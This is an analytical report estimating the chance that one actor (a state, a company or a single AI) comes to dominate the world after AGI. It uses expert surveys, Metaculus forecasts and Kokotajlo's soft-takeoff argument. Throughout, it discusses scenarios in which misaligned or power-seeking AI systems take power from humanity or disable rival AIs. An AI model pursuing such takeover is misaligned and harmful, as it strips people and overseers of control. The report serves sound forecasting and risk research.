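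The arithmetic supports the author, because the 1/4 already includes the possibility that alignment fails. But the essay doesn't divide that fraction between misaligned AI and misuse, so a reader who is more hopeful about alignment can't adjust the forecast to reflect that.

The author's reply describes the whole 58% as AI takeover, but the essay defines catastrophe more broadly. A dictator with an obedient superintelligence might also disempower everyone else, and the essay warns that putting complete power in a few hands could lead to "dystopian forms of stable authoritarianism". If the 58% includes the worst of these regimes, the chance that some state ends up ruling everyone is higher than 17%, though the reply suggests that such cases are a small part of the 58%.

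### How many catastrophes would leave one AI in charge

The essay treats every AI takeover as a catastrophe, so the broad count could be anywhere from 17%, if no catastrophe leaves one AI system in charge, to 75%, if every catastrophe does. The essay illustrates takeover with a story about one misaligned superintelligence, but we can't infer from one story how common that ending would be.

The closest thing to a direct estimate comes from *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021). In August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent the survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance and received 75 replies. They asked respondents to assume that AI had led to an existential catastrophe and to estimate the chance of each of five scenarios, or of something else.

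In the scenario labelled "Superintelligence", a single AI system with hostile goals quickly becomes capable of dominating the world. In another, several AI systems that have learned to seek influence eventually take it from people. In a third, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humanity permanently loses some of its influence. The other two scenarios are a war made worse by AI and the deliberate misuse of AI.

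The median answer for each of the five scenarios was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for other scenarios was 20%. Respondents disagreed widely. For the single hostile AI, the middle half of the answers ran from 5% to 20%, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. Respondents also had little confidence in their own answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (completely certain).

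If 10% to 12.5% of the essay's catastrophes left one AI system dominant, the broad count would be about 23% or 24%. These shares are probably too low, because the survey also covered war and misuse, while the essay forecasts AI takeover. A better comparison is between the single hostile AI and the other two scenarios in which AI systems gain power at humanity's expense. Clarke and colleagues report a mean answer of between 15% and 18% for each of these three scenarios, so the single AI accounts for 29% to 38% of their total. Applying that share to the 58% raises the broad count to between 34% and 39%.

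Even this share may miss some cases. The survey's description requires the single AI to become powerful quickly, so it excludes one that wins slowly. It also excludes a takeover by several AI systems in which one later defeats the rest. If thousands of copies of one model acted as one, we would count them as a single actor, but a respondent could reasonably have put them under the scenario with several AI systems.

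The survey counted any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. That includes a nuclear war in a world without AGI, if an aligned AGI would have prevented the war. In the discussion below *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, one respondent recalled being unsure whether to include such cases, and the organisers agreed that their instructions should have been clearer. Clarke also warned that the scenarios overlap.

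By 2020, 69% of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single hostile AI scenario since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues point out that these respondents may have decided some other catastrophe was likely to happen first, rather than come to doubt a fast takeoff.

#### Newer evidence

Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI. The experts gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years if companies and governments continue their existing practices. But the survey's threshold for catastrophic harm was about a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which falls far short of disempowering humanity. The estimate also combines harm from malicious people, misaligned AI systems and technical failures, so it cannot show how often one AI system would end up in charge.

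*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats the number of agents as a separate feature of a catastrophe, which it calls "polarity". It classifies a sudden loss of control as "single-agent" and illustrates it with a superintelligence that creates bioweapons and builds drones. This classification is useful for sorting scenarios but does not show how likely each one is.

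The essay *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a world that depends on aligning one dominant AI with a fairly stable one in which many AI systems compete and cooperate. It suggests that leading Western laboratories largely plan for the first. If they are wrong, a catastrophe might leave a growing population of AI systems with no ruler.

*AI Doom Markets*, by Kendiukhov, describes a play-money market on the question "If AI kills everyone, how will it do it?" The most popular answer was that AI gradually monopolises resources, and the second most popular was an engineered pandemic. One AI system or many could do either. A commenter noted that traders cannot collect their winnings if everyone is dead, so the prices in such markets amount to a poll in which people with more play money have more votes.

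Theory gives some reason to expect a higher share than the survey suggests. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue in *The Polarity Problem* that the first power-seeking AGI would have a motive to disable potential rivals before they could stop it. In their simplest model, it succeeds if attacks are quicker to prepare than defences, or if its lead over the runner-up is longer than the attack takes. They argue provisionally that each condition is fairly likely.

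Part of that case comes from cybersecurity. If an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different flaws, and the attack will succeed. With much larger resources, the defender can find and repair nearly all the flaws, and so may gain the advantage. It is unclear which situation would apply to rival AGIs.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also think a single superintelligence would be more dangerous to people than several. If one AGI in ten is aligned with human values, a single superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned, but a large population would include many that take humanity's side. If they are right, a disproportionate share of catastrophes would happen in worlds with one dominant AI. Suppose, as an invented example, that one AI and several are equally likely to shape the future, and that the chance of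 catastrophe is 90% with one and 45% with several. One AI would then dominate after two thirds of catastrophes, which would raise the essay's broad count to 56%.

They acknowledge a weakness in the argument: several superintelligences might fight long wars among themselves, with people as casualties. They still tentatively judge that several would be safer than one. We use one third as a working figure for the share of catastrophes that leave one AI system dominant, because it comes from people who were asked specifically about catastrophes. This gives a broad count of 36%. The evidence for the one-third figure is thin, so the full range of 17% to 75% should be reported with it.

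### What the essay counts as multipolar

The narrow count also depends on how the essay classifies the worlds in which humanity keeps its power. In the story it calls multipolar, the nuclear-armed states move all frontier AI development into one complex of data centres, under inspections strict enough to rule out secret projects, and then build one superintelligence together.

Bostrom's definition of a singleton could easily cover this world, because the joint project might be the highest decision-making agency. Our definition counts the world as unipolar if the project can overrule its own members, and as multipolar if each government can withdraw with enough AI to defend itself. The essay leaves open which of these would hold, though any member government would presumably struggle to resist alone a superintelligence that history's strongest governments had built in one place. Countries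 without nuclear weapons would have no say in either case.

In another story with the same ending, one state secretly tries to gain a decisive advantage, other nuclear powers discover the project, and their threats force it to join a multinational one. In a different story, the leading nations deter each other by being ready to sabotage any AI project that gets too far ahead, an arrangement known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. They eventually agree to a treaty that superintelligent systems enforce, so that no nation can ever conquer a large part of the world. If the enforcer is one body that can override every nation, it too may be a singleton, even though its task is to prevent domination.

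A leader that gives up its advantage is no longer a dominant actor, but its AI might still be one if the only way to give all humans a roughly equal say is to leave a single system in charge of carrying out their wishes.

The author does not divide the 25% among these stories. If none of them is unipolar, the narrow count stays at 17%, and if all of them are, it rises to 42%. Halving the chance of catastrophe also raised it to 42%, but here the rise comes entirely from how we define unipolar. If we also treated every catastrophe as leaving one AI system dominant, the broad count would reach 100%, leaving no multipolar future in the essay.

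The choice affects the safety estimates too. The essay gives multipolar attempts a 3/4 chance of avoiding catastrophe. The argument that several superintelligences are safer than one cannot explain this estimate, because the joint project builds only one. The project's better odds would have to come from slower, more careful work.

Two of the multipolar stories also begin with a state that is trying to dominate or already has the means to. The table leaves out this possibility because it counts every bid for dominance that avoids catastrophe as a success. The author may have classified attempts by what the leading project ends up doing. If not, some of the 17% belongs in the multipolar column. For example, if a quarter of the bids that avoid catastrophe ended with the leader sharing power, the narrow count would fall to 12.5% and the multipolar outcome would rise to 29%.

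The essay gives a precedent for rivals failing to act in time. After a defector revealed the secret Soviet biological weapons programme, foreign governments took two years to inspect it. The author suggests that with superintelligence, a delay of a few months might be enough for the leader to win.

### Adding the 2050 deadline

The percentages in *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* are for eventual outcomes, so they must be lowered for a deadline of 1 January 2050. The author gives a 50% chance that superintelligence will exist by the end of 2031 and expects the world to settle into one of the three outcomes soon afterwards, or even before. If the probability of each outcome doesn't depend on when superintelligence arrives, the chance of a unipolar outcome by the end of 2031 is half of 17%, or about 8.5%.

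The essay gives no probability that the matter will be settled by 2050. It must be at least 50%, the probability for 2031, which puts the narrow count between 8% and 17%. We can tighten that range by assuming how quickly the chance that nothing has been settled shrinks after 2031. If it halves every six years, it falls from 50% to about 6% by the end of 2049, so the probability for 2050 is 94%. If it halves only once in those eighteen years, it falls to 25%, and the probability is 75%.

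| Chance of a unipolar outcome (our calculations) | Eventually | By the end of 2031 | Before 2050, if 75% settled | Before 2050, if 94% settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow count | 17% | 8% | 13% | 16% |
| Broad count, if a third of catastrophes leave one AI dominant | 36% | 18% | 27% | 34% |
| Broad count, if all catastrophes do | 75% | 38% | 56% | 70% |

The faster schedule seems closer to the author's view, since the author calls a future without superintelligence very unlikely. But the author also allows that a global moratorium or mutual sabotage could delay superintelligence by up to a few decades, possibly past 2050. A global nuclear war could set civilisation back by decades or centuries. The author does not count such a war as an existential catastrophe, because survivors would eventually face a similar choice, but the war would rule out most routes to dominance before the deadline.

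The calculation also assumes that an early superintelligence and a late one lead to the same mix of outcomes. The author thinks an early arrival would leave very little time to negotiate a multinational agreement. Futures settled before 2050 should therefore contain more bids for dominance and more catastrophes than the average future. The narrow count could be too high or too low, because more states would try to dominate but fewer would keep control of what they built. The broad count is more likely to be too low, since it includes both successful bids and takeovers by a single AI system.

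## Metaculus forecasts for five years after AGI

In July 2024 Metaculus held a "focus week" on what the world might look like five years after AGI. The week produced the *Five Years After AGI* series of questions, on topics from poverty to nuclear deterrence. Will Aldred, who wrote several of the questions, announced the week in *'Five Years After AGI' Focus Week happening over at Metaculus*. Aldred complained that the leaders of AGI companies talk freely about scientific advances but seem deliberately vague about power, including whether their companies will have a lot of it or all of it.

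Two of the questions bear directly on dominance. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world* (2024) is about the world economy. Its forecast was 7% in late 2024, 3% in July 2025, with 58 forecasters, and 6% in November 2025. The forecast that an AI company will be a military power fell from 10% in early 2025 to 6% in November 2025.

The forecasts behind these medians varied widely. In October 2024 the average forecast of economic domination on Metaculus was 14.1%, twice the median, so a minority of forecasters must have thought it much more likely than the rest did. Aldred advised readers to defer to the community on short-term geopolitical questions, but to look at how forecasters reason before giving much weight to certain long-term ones.

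Neither event is quite a unipolar outcome. A company could be a military power alongside the United States and China, which would leave the world multipolar. A company that dominated the world economy might still have to obey its own government. Both questions also leave out dominance by a state. We use the 6% for economic domination as a rough estimate of the chance that a company becomes the dominant actor, an outcome that is one part of the common target.

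In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave a 30% chance of yes to *Five years after AGI, will nuclear deterrence no longer hold?* (will_aldred, 2024), though only 34 people had answered. A state would probably have to escape nuclear deterrence before it could override the other nuclear powers, so 30% is a loose ceiling on the chance that a state becomes dominant this way within five years of AGI. The true figure may be far lower, because deterrence could also fail in a way that leaves several states able to destroy one another.

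The low figures for company dominance are consistent with the other forecasts in the series. Metaculus users expect that five years after AGI, the world economy will be growing by about 7.4% a year and about 40% of the US population will be employed, compared with roughly 60% now. These would be enormous changes, but the growth rate is far below the 20–30% a year that defines transformative AI in Metaculus's singleton question.

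### If AGI comes after 2030

Both questions close on 1 January 2036. Five years can pass between AGI and that date only if AGI arrives by the end of 2030, so the meaning of the 6% depends on what happens to the question if AGI comes later. Metaculus leaves that decision to its administrators, who could annul the question, resolve it as "no" because no company met the test in time, or postpone it until five years after AGI. Forecasters who expect different decisions should give different answers, even if they agree about AI.

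The table shows what the 6% would mean in each case. We calculated the conversions ourselves, using a 51% chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2030, a 90% chance that it arrives by the end of 2044 and a 1% chance of extinction, all explained below. The last column assumes that dominance is equally likely after early and late AGI.

| Decision if AGI comes after 2030 | What the 6% measures | Dominance by 2036 | Dominance before 2050 |
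|---|---|---|---|
| Annul | Chance of dominance if AGI arrives by the end of 2030 | 3% | 5% |
| Settle as "no" | Chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2030 and dominance follows | 6% | 10% |
| Postpone | Average chance of dominance over all arrival dates | 3% | 5% |

If forecasters expect the question to resolve "no" when AGI arrives late, they have already lowered their answers to allow for that possibility, and multiplying those answers by the chance of early AGI would count it twice. Their 6% would then imply a 12% chance of dominance if AGI arrives in time.

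Annulment or postponement seems more likely than a "no" resolution, because the same series includes questions about how many people will be alive and how fast the economy will be growing five years after AGI, and numerical questions can't resolve as "no". Administrators could still treat the yes-or-no questions differently. The calculations below assume annulment unless otherwise noted.

### Removing the date condition

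Metaculus users' median forecast for the arrival of the first general AI system is 8 November 2030, with a 25% chance that it arrives before 26 March 2028 and a 25% chance that it arrives after October 2036. The median falls less than two months before the end of 2030, so the chance of AGI by the end of that year is about 51%. Multiplying this by the 6% chance of dominance gives 3.1%, or 3.0% after allowing for a 1% chance of extinction.

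Using the average forecast from October 2024 instead of the median would give 7%, so the choice between average and median changes the estimate more than the date condition does.

The 3% leaves out cases where AGI arrives between 2031 and 2035 and a company becomes dominant before 2036. Using the quartiles above, we estimate a 21% chance that AGI arrives in those years. If the chance of dominance in the shorter time left is no higher than 6%, these cases add at most 1.3 percentage points, for a total of about 4%.

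The result also depends on the test for AGI. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* reproduces the criteria for the "general" system. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges try to unmask it, and average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions in many subjects. It must also assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari racing car, given suitable robotic equipment and written instructions.

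An AI system that could run a company or plan a war might therefore not count as AGI if it could not assemble a model car. The struggle for power could begin, and perhaps end, before the five years start. Metaculus gives a 75% chance that AI will pass its easier "weakly general" test before November 2029. If that test defined AGI, the chance of AGI before the end of 2030 would be at least 75%, and the 6% would convert to between 4.5% and 5.9% by 2036.

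### Extinction matters little to some forecasters and a lot to others

Forecasters in the series also assume that AGI has not caused human extinction. Removing this condition requires an estimate of the chance of extinction. *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024) had a forecast of 2% in October 2025 and 1% in the newest figures, from 168 forecasters. At 1%, removing the condition lowers the 6% forecast to 5.94%, a negligible difference.

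Aldred was far more worried than that. The focus week's announcement gives a "p(doom)", an informal term for the chance of an AI catastrophe, of around 60%. Aldred did not think survival was likely, but wanted people to think about worlds that survive AGI because the stakes in those worlds are high.

The 60% and the 1% measure different things. Aldred set no deadline, while the Metaculus question sets one five years after AGI. "Doom" also often includes futures in which humanity survives but permanently loses its power. A forecaster could therefore give 1% for extinction within five years and 60% for eventual doom without contradiction.

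We can use another Metaculus question to estimate how much of the 60% might fall within the five years. Forecasters had to assume that an AI catastrophe drives humanity extinct before 2300. Their median date for the last human death was February 2046, and they gave a 25% chance that it would come before May 2033. If Aldred's 60% were all extinction and followed the same timing, we calculate that the probability of extinction before 2036 would be between 15% and 30%.

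The next table applies several chances of extinction to the same 6% forecast.

| Extinction within five years of AGI | Dominance five years after AGI | Dominance by 2036, with a 51% chance of AGI by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (Metaculus) | 5.9% | 3.0% |
| 15% | 5.1% | 2.6% |
| 30% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| 60% (if all of Aldred's p(doom) fell within five years) | 2.4% | 1.2% |

The survival condition thus lowers the estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point for a forecaster who accepts the 1%, and by more than half for someone who expects extinction to come quickly. That person might also disagree with the 6%. Someone who thinks AGI confers enormous power could see a high chance that it destroys humanity, and also a high chance that its owner ends up in charge if it doesn't.

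There are reasons to doubt the 1%. If humans go extinct, nobody will be left to penalise forecasters who gave extinction too low a chance. The Metaculus figures are also hard to reconcile. In October 2025, users gave a 2% chance that AI would reduce humanity below 5,000 people before 2100, and also a 2% chance that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. Yet in the forecast for the last human death, half of the risk falls after early 2046, more than five years after most of the expected AGI dates. The five-year figure should therefore be well below the figure for the century. Different people answered each question, and errors of one percentage point are easy to make with probabilities this small.

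Even with a perfect extinction forecast, the 6% would still include any futures in which people survive but a company's AI has taken power from everyone, including the company. These futures belong only in the broad count.

### Extending the forecast to 2050

Late AGI matters much more with a deadline of 2050, because a five-year period can end by then if AGI arrives by the end of 2044. Metaculus users give a 50% chance that AGI will not have arrived by November 2030 and a 25% chance that it will not have arrived by October 2036. If this chance keeps halving every six years, it will be about 10% at the end of 2044, which leaves a 39% chance that AGI arrives between 2031 and 2044. Without that assumption, the quartiles imply only that AGI has at least a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2044, so the 39% could be as low as 24%.

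The chance of dominance within five years of AGI, before 2050, is then

0.99 × (0.51 × 6% + 0.39 × L)

where L is the chance of dominance if AGI comes late. If Metaculus annuls the question after a late AGI, forecasters have no reason to think about L at all, and their 6% tells us nothing about it. Our calculations for several values are:

| L, the chance of dominance after late AGI | Dominance before 2050 |
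|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 4.2% |
| 6% | 5.3% |
| 12% | 7.7% |
| 100% | 42% |

The published forecasts rule out so little that even the implausible last row is consistent with them. Any single-digit figure depends on an assumption about L.

The formula also leaves out dominance achieved more than five years after AGI. If AGI arrives in 2028, a company has more than twenty years to become dominant before 2050, but the Metaculus forecast covers only the first five. Perhaps no company could become dominant after that, because rivals would catch up or governments would step in. Otherwise, the chance that a company becomes dominant by 2050 keeps growing after the fifth year.

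To see how much this could add, suppose the chance of dominance is the same in every year after AGI, so that a 6% chance over five years is about 1.2% a year. The table applies this rate to Metaculus's dates, using a typical arrival date within each period and ignoring the small risk of extinction.

| AGI arrives | Probability | Typical years left before 2050 | Chance of dominance before 2050 | Contribution |
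|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 26 March 2028 | 25% | 22.5 | 24% | 6.1% |
| From then to 8 November 2030 | 25% | 20.5 | 22% | 5.6% |
| From then to October 2036 | 25% | 16 | 18% | 4.5% |
| From then to the end of 2049 | 20% | 8 | 9% | 1.9% |
| Not before 2050 | 5% | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Total | 100% | | | 18% |

The same 6% can therefore imply a chance of about 5% before 2050 if a company must win within five years, or 18% if its chances never decline. The lower figure seems more accurate for a company, because a government that sees one taking over the economy has time to tax it, break it up or nationalise it. This assumes that governments behave as they usually do, and an AI company with a large enough lead might be able to stop them.

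### A panel with much later dates

All these conversions rely on Metaculus's dates for AGI, but other forecasters expect it much later. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast for AGI is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

Those dates assume that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. Panellists first estimated the chance of this, and the median was 80% in both groups. They then forecast when it would happen, assuming that it does. The experts gave a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065.

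Multiplying the conditional probabilities by 80% gives the unconditional chance of AGI, which we calculate as 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. It reaches 50% in about 2057. For superforecasters, the chance is 40% by 2047. These figures are only a rough guide to what the panel believes, because we multiplied one median by another. But quoting "2050" as the experts' expected date for AGI makes it seem about seven years closer than their answers imply.

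Using the experts' dates, the chance of AGI by the end of 2044 is about 30%, roughly midway between the figures for 2039 and 2050. Multiplying this by a 6% chance of dominance within five years of AGI gives a 1.8% chance of dominance before 2050, about a third of the 5.3% we get from Metaculus's dates. The chance of dominance before 2036 is below 1.2%, because the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 must be less than 20%.

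Part of the gap comes from the panel's definition of AGI. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks. It needs no robotic skill, but the standard for office work is much higher than passing a Turing test and an exam. Five years after such a system appears, AI may have been reshaping the balance of power for a decade. The panel's experts could therefore agree with Metaculus users about when dominance is likely and still give a much later date for AGI. Combining the panel's dates with the Metaculus 6%, as we did above, probably understates the chance of dominance.

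The panel may also underestimate the speed of AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated that progress most, while experts did better but still expected too little. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve an open mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

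Most of these misses concern benchmarks, mathematics and AI company revenue. But Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. The panel's definition of AGI depends on cost and on performance in every office occupation, where progress may lag behind test scores. Todd's results are a good reason to move the panel's dates earlier, but not to replace them with Metaculus's dates for an easier test.

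### Does early AGI make dominance more likely?

L would be easier to estimate if we knew whether dominance is more likely after early AGI or late AGI. Past forecasts offer a weak test. If forecasters think early AGI favours dominance, their dominance forecasts should fall when they start to expect AGI later.

In early 2025, the median date in Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) was April 2030, and the forecast that an AI company will be a military power was 10%. The military forecast had fallen to 6% by November 2025, and the median date had moved to April 2033 by February 2026. A lower forecast alongside a later date is the expected pattern, but it would also appear if forecasters thought the question would resolve as "no" after a late AGI. The forecast for economic domination fell from 7% to 3% and then doubled within four months. With about sixty forecasters,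 a few new answers may explain all of these changes.

An early AGI could make domination by one actor either more or less likely. It may come with a fast takeoff, and it leaves governments less time to negotiate a treaty or write laws. But it would probably come from methods that several companies already use, so the runner-up might be only weeks behind. In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a lead that short protects the leader only if the leader can attack even faster. There would also be fewer robots and automated factories for an early AGI to use, which could slow any attempt to turn intelligence into military or economic control.

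The timing of AGI may affect who dominates more than whether anyone does. Metaculus users give an 87% chance that the first AGI will be developed within a for-profit corporation, and 11% that it will be developed within a government project. But their median date for the launch of a national AGI effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme is February 2028. In November 2025 they gave a 20% chance that the US government would take control of an American AI company or project before 2029. A private company will probably own AGI if it comes in 2027, but by 2040 governments will have had many more years to take over the leading projects.

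Late AGI could be more or less likely than early AGI to lead to dominance. How much this matters depends on what Metaculus does with the question if AGI arrives late. If Metaculus annuls it, the 6% forecast applies only to early AGI. The probability of dominance before 2050 is then 4.2% if late AGI is half as likely as early AGI to lead to it, and 7.7% if late AGI is twice as likely.

If Metaculus postpones the question instead, the 6% is an average over early and late arrivals of AGI. Suppose dominance is twice as likely after early AGI. To average 6%, the chance must be 7.9% after early AGI and 4.0% after late AGI, which gives 4.0% by 2036 and 5.5% before 2050. If dominance is twice as likely after late AGI, the results are 2.0% and 5.1%. The estimate for 2036 halves, but the one for 2050 changes little because Metaculus users think AGI will probably arrive well before then.

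These figures still cover only companies. If a later arrival of AGI mainly makes the dominant actor a state instead of a company, L should be low for the Metaculus question, even though the chance that some actor dominates has not fallen.

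## Estimates that depend on takeoff speed

The Metaculus forecasts for companies don't mention takeoff speed, but many people who think about dominance treat it as the main condition. To calculate an estimate that doesn't assume a particular takeoff speed, we need three numbers from a forecaster: the chance of dominance after a fast takeoff, the chance after a slow one, and the chance that takeoff is fast.

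Forecasts of takeoff speed are easy to find, but none of the forecasters in the earlier sections published estimates of how likely one actor is to dominate if takeoff is fast or if it is slow. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, did publish an estimate for a slow takeoff, but he has since rejected the main argument behind it.

### The case for dominance after a soft takeoff

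People who expect a slow or "soft" takeoff often compare it to the Industrial Revolution, when many firms and countries innovated at once, trade and theft spread the results, and no country pulled far enough ahead to rule the rest. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, accepted the comparison but not the conclusion that no one would dominate. He started from AI researcher Paul Christiano's slogan that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Even then, he argued, there is "a 30%+ chance" that a single AI project, or a single AI, will be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

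Kokotajlo begins by imagining wars between countries from different periods. In chess's Elo system, a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90% of the time. Kokotajlo guesses that on a similar scale for war, Germany in 1939 would have rated about 400 points above the entire world of 1910. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. He concludes from cases like these that several times in the past 300 years, a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world.

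He then divides the thirty years by the speed-up. If technology advances 10 times as fast, three years bring as much progress as thirty years used to, so a three-year lead should be enough. If it advances 100 times as fast, a lead of 0.3 years, or less than four months, should be enough.

The leader could build such a lead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined, by keeping its own discoveries secret while using everything that others publish. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because people and institutions would stay much the same. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four years longer than the United States to build a bomb. England failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thinks a whole economy leaks far more than one AI project. He also expected investors or governments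 to support the leader for about five years, so it would not have to reveal its inventions by selling them.

Rivals might respond by pooling their research and shutting the leader out. Kokotajlo thought this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. If a coalition succeeded, he would count it as one more project that could dominate.

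One of his calculations seems to be wrong. In his story of a soft takeoff, the leader starts one year ahead, and leaks, spying and sales cut this to six months. He equates six months with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but he assumes progress is 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, which gives 5 to 50 years. By his thirty-year standard, a six-month lead is enough only if progress is at least 60 times as fast.

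The 30% also differs from our common target because it has no deadline and is the chance that someone is able to take over, whether or not they do. Kokotajlo did not expect a human group to take over the world. He was more worried that a misaligned AI inside the leading project would. That outcome belongs only in the broad count. He thought a project with an aligned AI might hold back and, for example, help the United Nations enforce a ban on unauthorised AGI projects. That project would be a dominant actor only if its lead lasted.

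### Why a lead in time shrinks

By January 2021 Kokotajlo had found a mistake in the argument. He explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused two ways of measuring a lead: the number of ideas only the leader has, and the time its rival would need to catch up. When everyone innovates faster, the rival can make up the same gap in ideas in less time.

Suppose the runner-up gains 100 ideas a year and the leader has 300 ideas that the runner-up lacks. The leader is about three years ahead. If the runner-up starts gaining 1,000 ideas a year, those 300 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 such ideas.

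A leading project's chance of dominating depends on how much of its progress is its own. In Kokotajlo's model, a project makes discoveries at a rate proportional to the number of ideas it already has. If every project keeps all its discoveries secret, the leader and the runner-up follow the same path three years apart. The gap grows from 300 ideas to 3,000 as progress becomes ten times faster, so the runner-up stays three years behind. Kokotajlo compares the projects to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway. The distance between them increases, but the second car passes each point three seconds after the first.

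He thinks it more realistic that the leader finds only 10% of its new ideas itself and gets the other 90% from public research. Public ideas reach both projects, so only secret discoveries widen the gap. If the leader's stock of ideas grows by 10% a year, the gap grows by only 1% a year. We calculate that by the time the stock has grown tenfold, the gap has grown by a factor of 10^0.1, or 1.26, from 300 ideas to 378. The runner-up is by then gaining 1,000 ideas a year, so the lead amounts to four and a half months.

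The table gives our calculations for other shares. The leader always starts three years ahead, and the last row shows the lead it needs under the thirty-year rule.

| Share of the leader's new ideas that it finds itself and keeps secret | Lead when progress is 10 times faster | Lead when progress is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 months | 36 months |
| 50% | 11 months | 3.6 months |
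| 30% | 7 months | 1.4 months |
| 10% | 4.5 months | 0.6 months |
| Lead needed | 36 months | 3.6 months |

A leader that relies entirely on its own secret research has enough of a lead in both columns. A leader that finds half of its ideas itself has just enough when progress is 100 times faster. One that finds 10% of its ideas itself has an eighth to a sixth of the lead it needs.

A reader asked Kokotajlo whether taking over might depend on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time, and he answered "Maybe". Under his thirty-year rule, the two measures give the same result. The required time shrinks exactly as fast as progress speeds up, so the required number of ideas stays at 3,000, and a leader that starts with 300 secret ideas has to increase its advantage tenfold. Kokotajlo similarly writes that keeping a three-year lead throughout a soft takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year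 lead into a thirty-year lead would have been in the twentieth century.

### What is left of the 30%

Kokotajlo still thinks a soft takeoff could give one project a decisive advantage. But he says his main argument now leads to "something close to the opposite conclusion", because the more projects share in a takeoff, the harder it is for one of them to stay ahead. The correction suggests a figure lower than 30%, but he did not give a new one, so we don't use the 30% as a current estimate.

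Kokotajlo also gives reasons not to make the estimate too low. Even in a takeoff lasting several years, 30% of the important research might happen inside one company, and he thinks that would probably be enough. Our table suggests it would not be, because if everyone else publishes, a company doing 30% of the research would have to start about seven and a half years ahead to have the lead it needs when progress is 100 times faster. His guess could still be right if thirty years is too strict a standard, or if extra ideas speed up research more than his model assumes.

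Another commenter suggested that technology may speed up much more than leaks, theft and spying do, which would make secrets easier to keep than in earlier periods of rapid change. Kokotajlo agreed that this matters but was unsure whether it could outweigh the shrinking lead. He concluded that a decisive advantage is probably more likely this time than in the past.

The correction lowers the chance of dominance after a slow takeoff but barely changes it after a fast one. If AI systems inside one company do most of the research within a few months, public ideas contribute little and rivals have no time to copy the company's own ideas. With the correction, the overall estimate therefore depends more on the probability of a fast takeoff.

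Eli Lifland, another author of *AI 2027*, thinks a two-month lead is very large during a fast takeoff (AXRP podcast interview, *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026). The leader could use computer chips so much better than its rivals that they might sell it theirs. Two months is a sixth of the year that *AI 2027* allows between the automation of coding and superintelligence, but only a sixtieth of a ten-year takeoff.

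Lifland gives no probability that the leader would win. He is not sure whether one company would end up in control if three with aligned AI were nearly level, and he thinks it could depend on which one the government favoured. He also allows that two governments might decide the future together after a fast takeoff, which would leave the world multipolar.

The lead may also be smaller than these authors once assumed. *AI 2027* has a single American company well ahead of the others, partly because OpenAI seemed to be ahead when the authors began writing in early 2024. Lifland now expects a closer race, since computing power has turned out to be less concentrated than he expected. Kokotajlo agrees that no company is likely to lead by as much as the one in the scenario. The gap between countries is wider. In its mid-2026 update, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, put Chinese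 models about seven months behind the best American ones. Under the thirty-year rule, a seven-month lead would be decisive only if progress were about 50 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution.

### How long takeoff might last

Several forecasters have published probabilities for the length of takeoff. They start and stop the clock at different points.

| Forecaster | From | To | Chance of taking less than a given time |
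|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus users, October 2026 | first "weakly general" AI | first superintelligent AI | 25% under 8 months, 50% under 28 months, 75% under 117 months |
| Alexander, 2026 | AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields | 25% under 1 year, 50% under 4 years, 75% under 10 years |
| Alexander, 2026 | the same | AI that could advance technology by a century in one year | 25% under 2 years, 50% under 10 years, 75% under 50 years |
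| Alexander, 2026 | the same | the point of no return | 25% under 3 years, 50% under 10 years, 75% under 50 years |
| Lifland, 2025–26 | AI that can replace a leading company's programmers | AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks | 30% under 1 year, 50% under 2 years, 80% under about 10 years |

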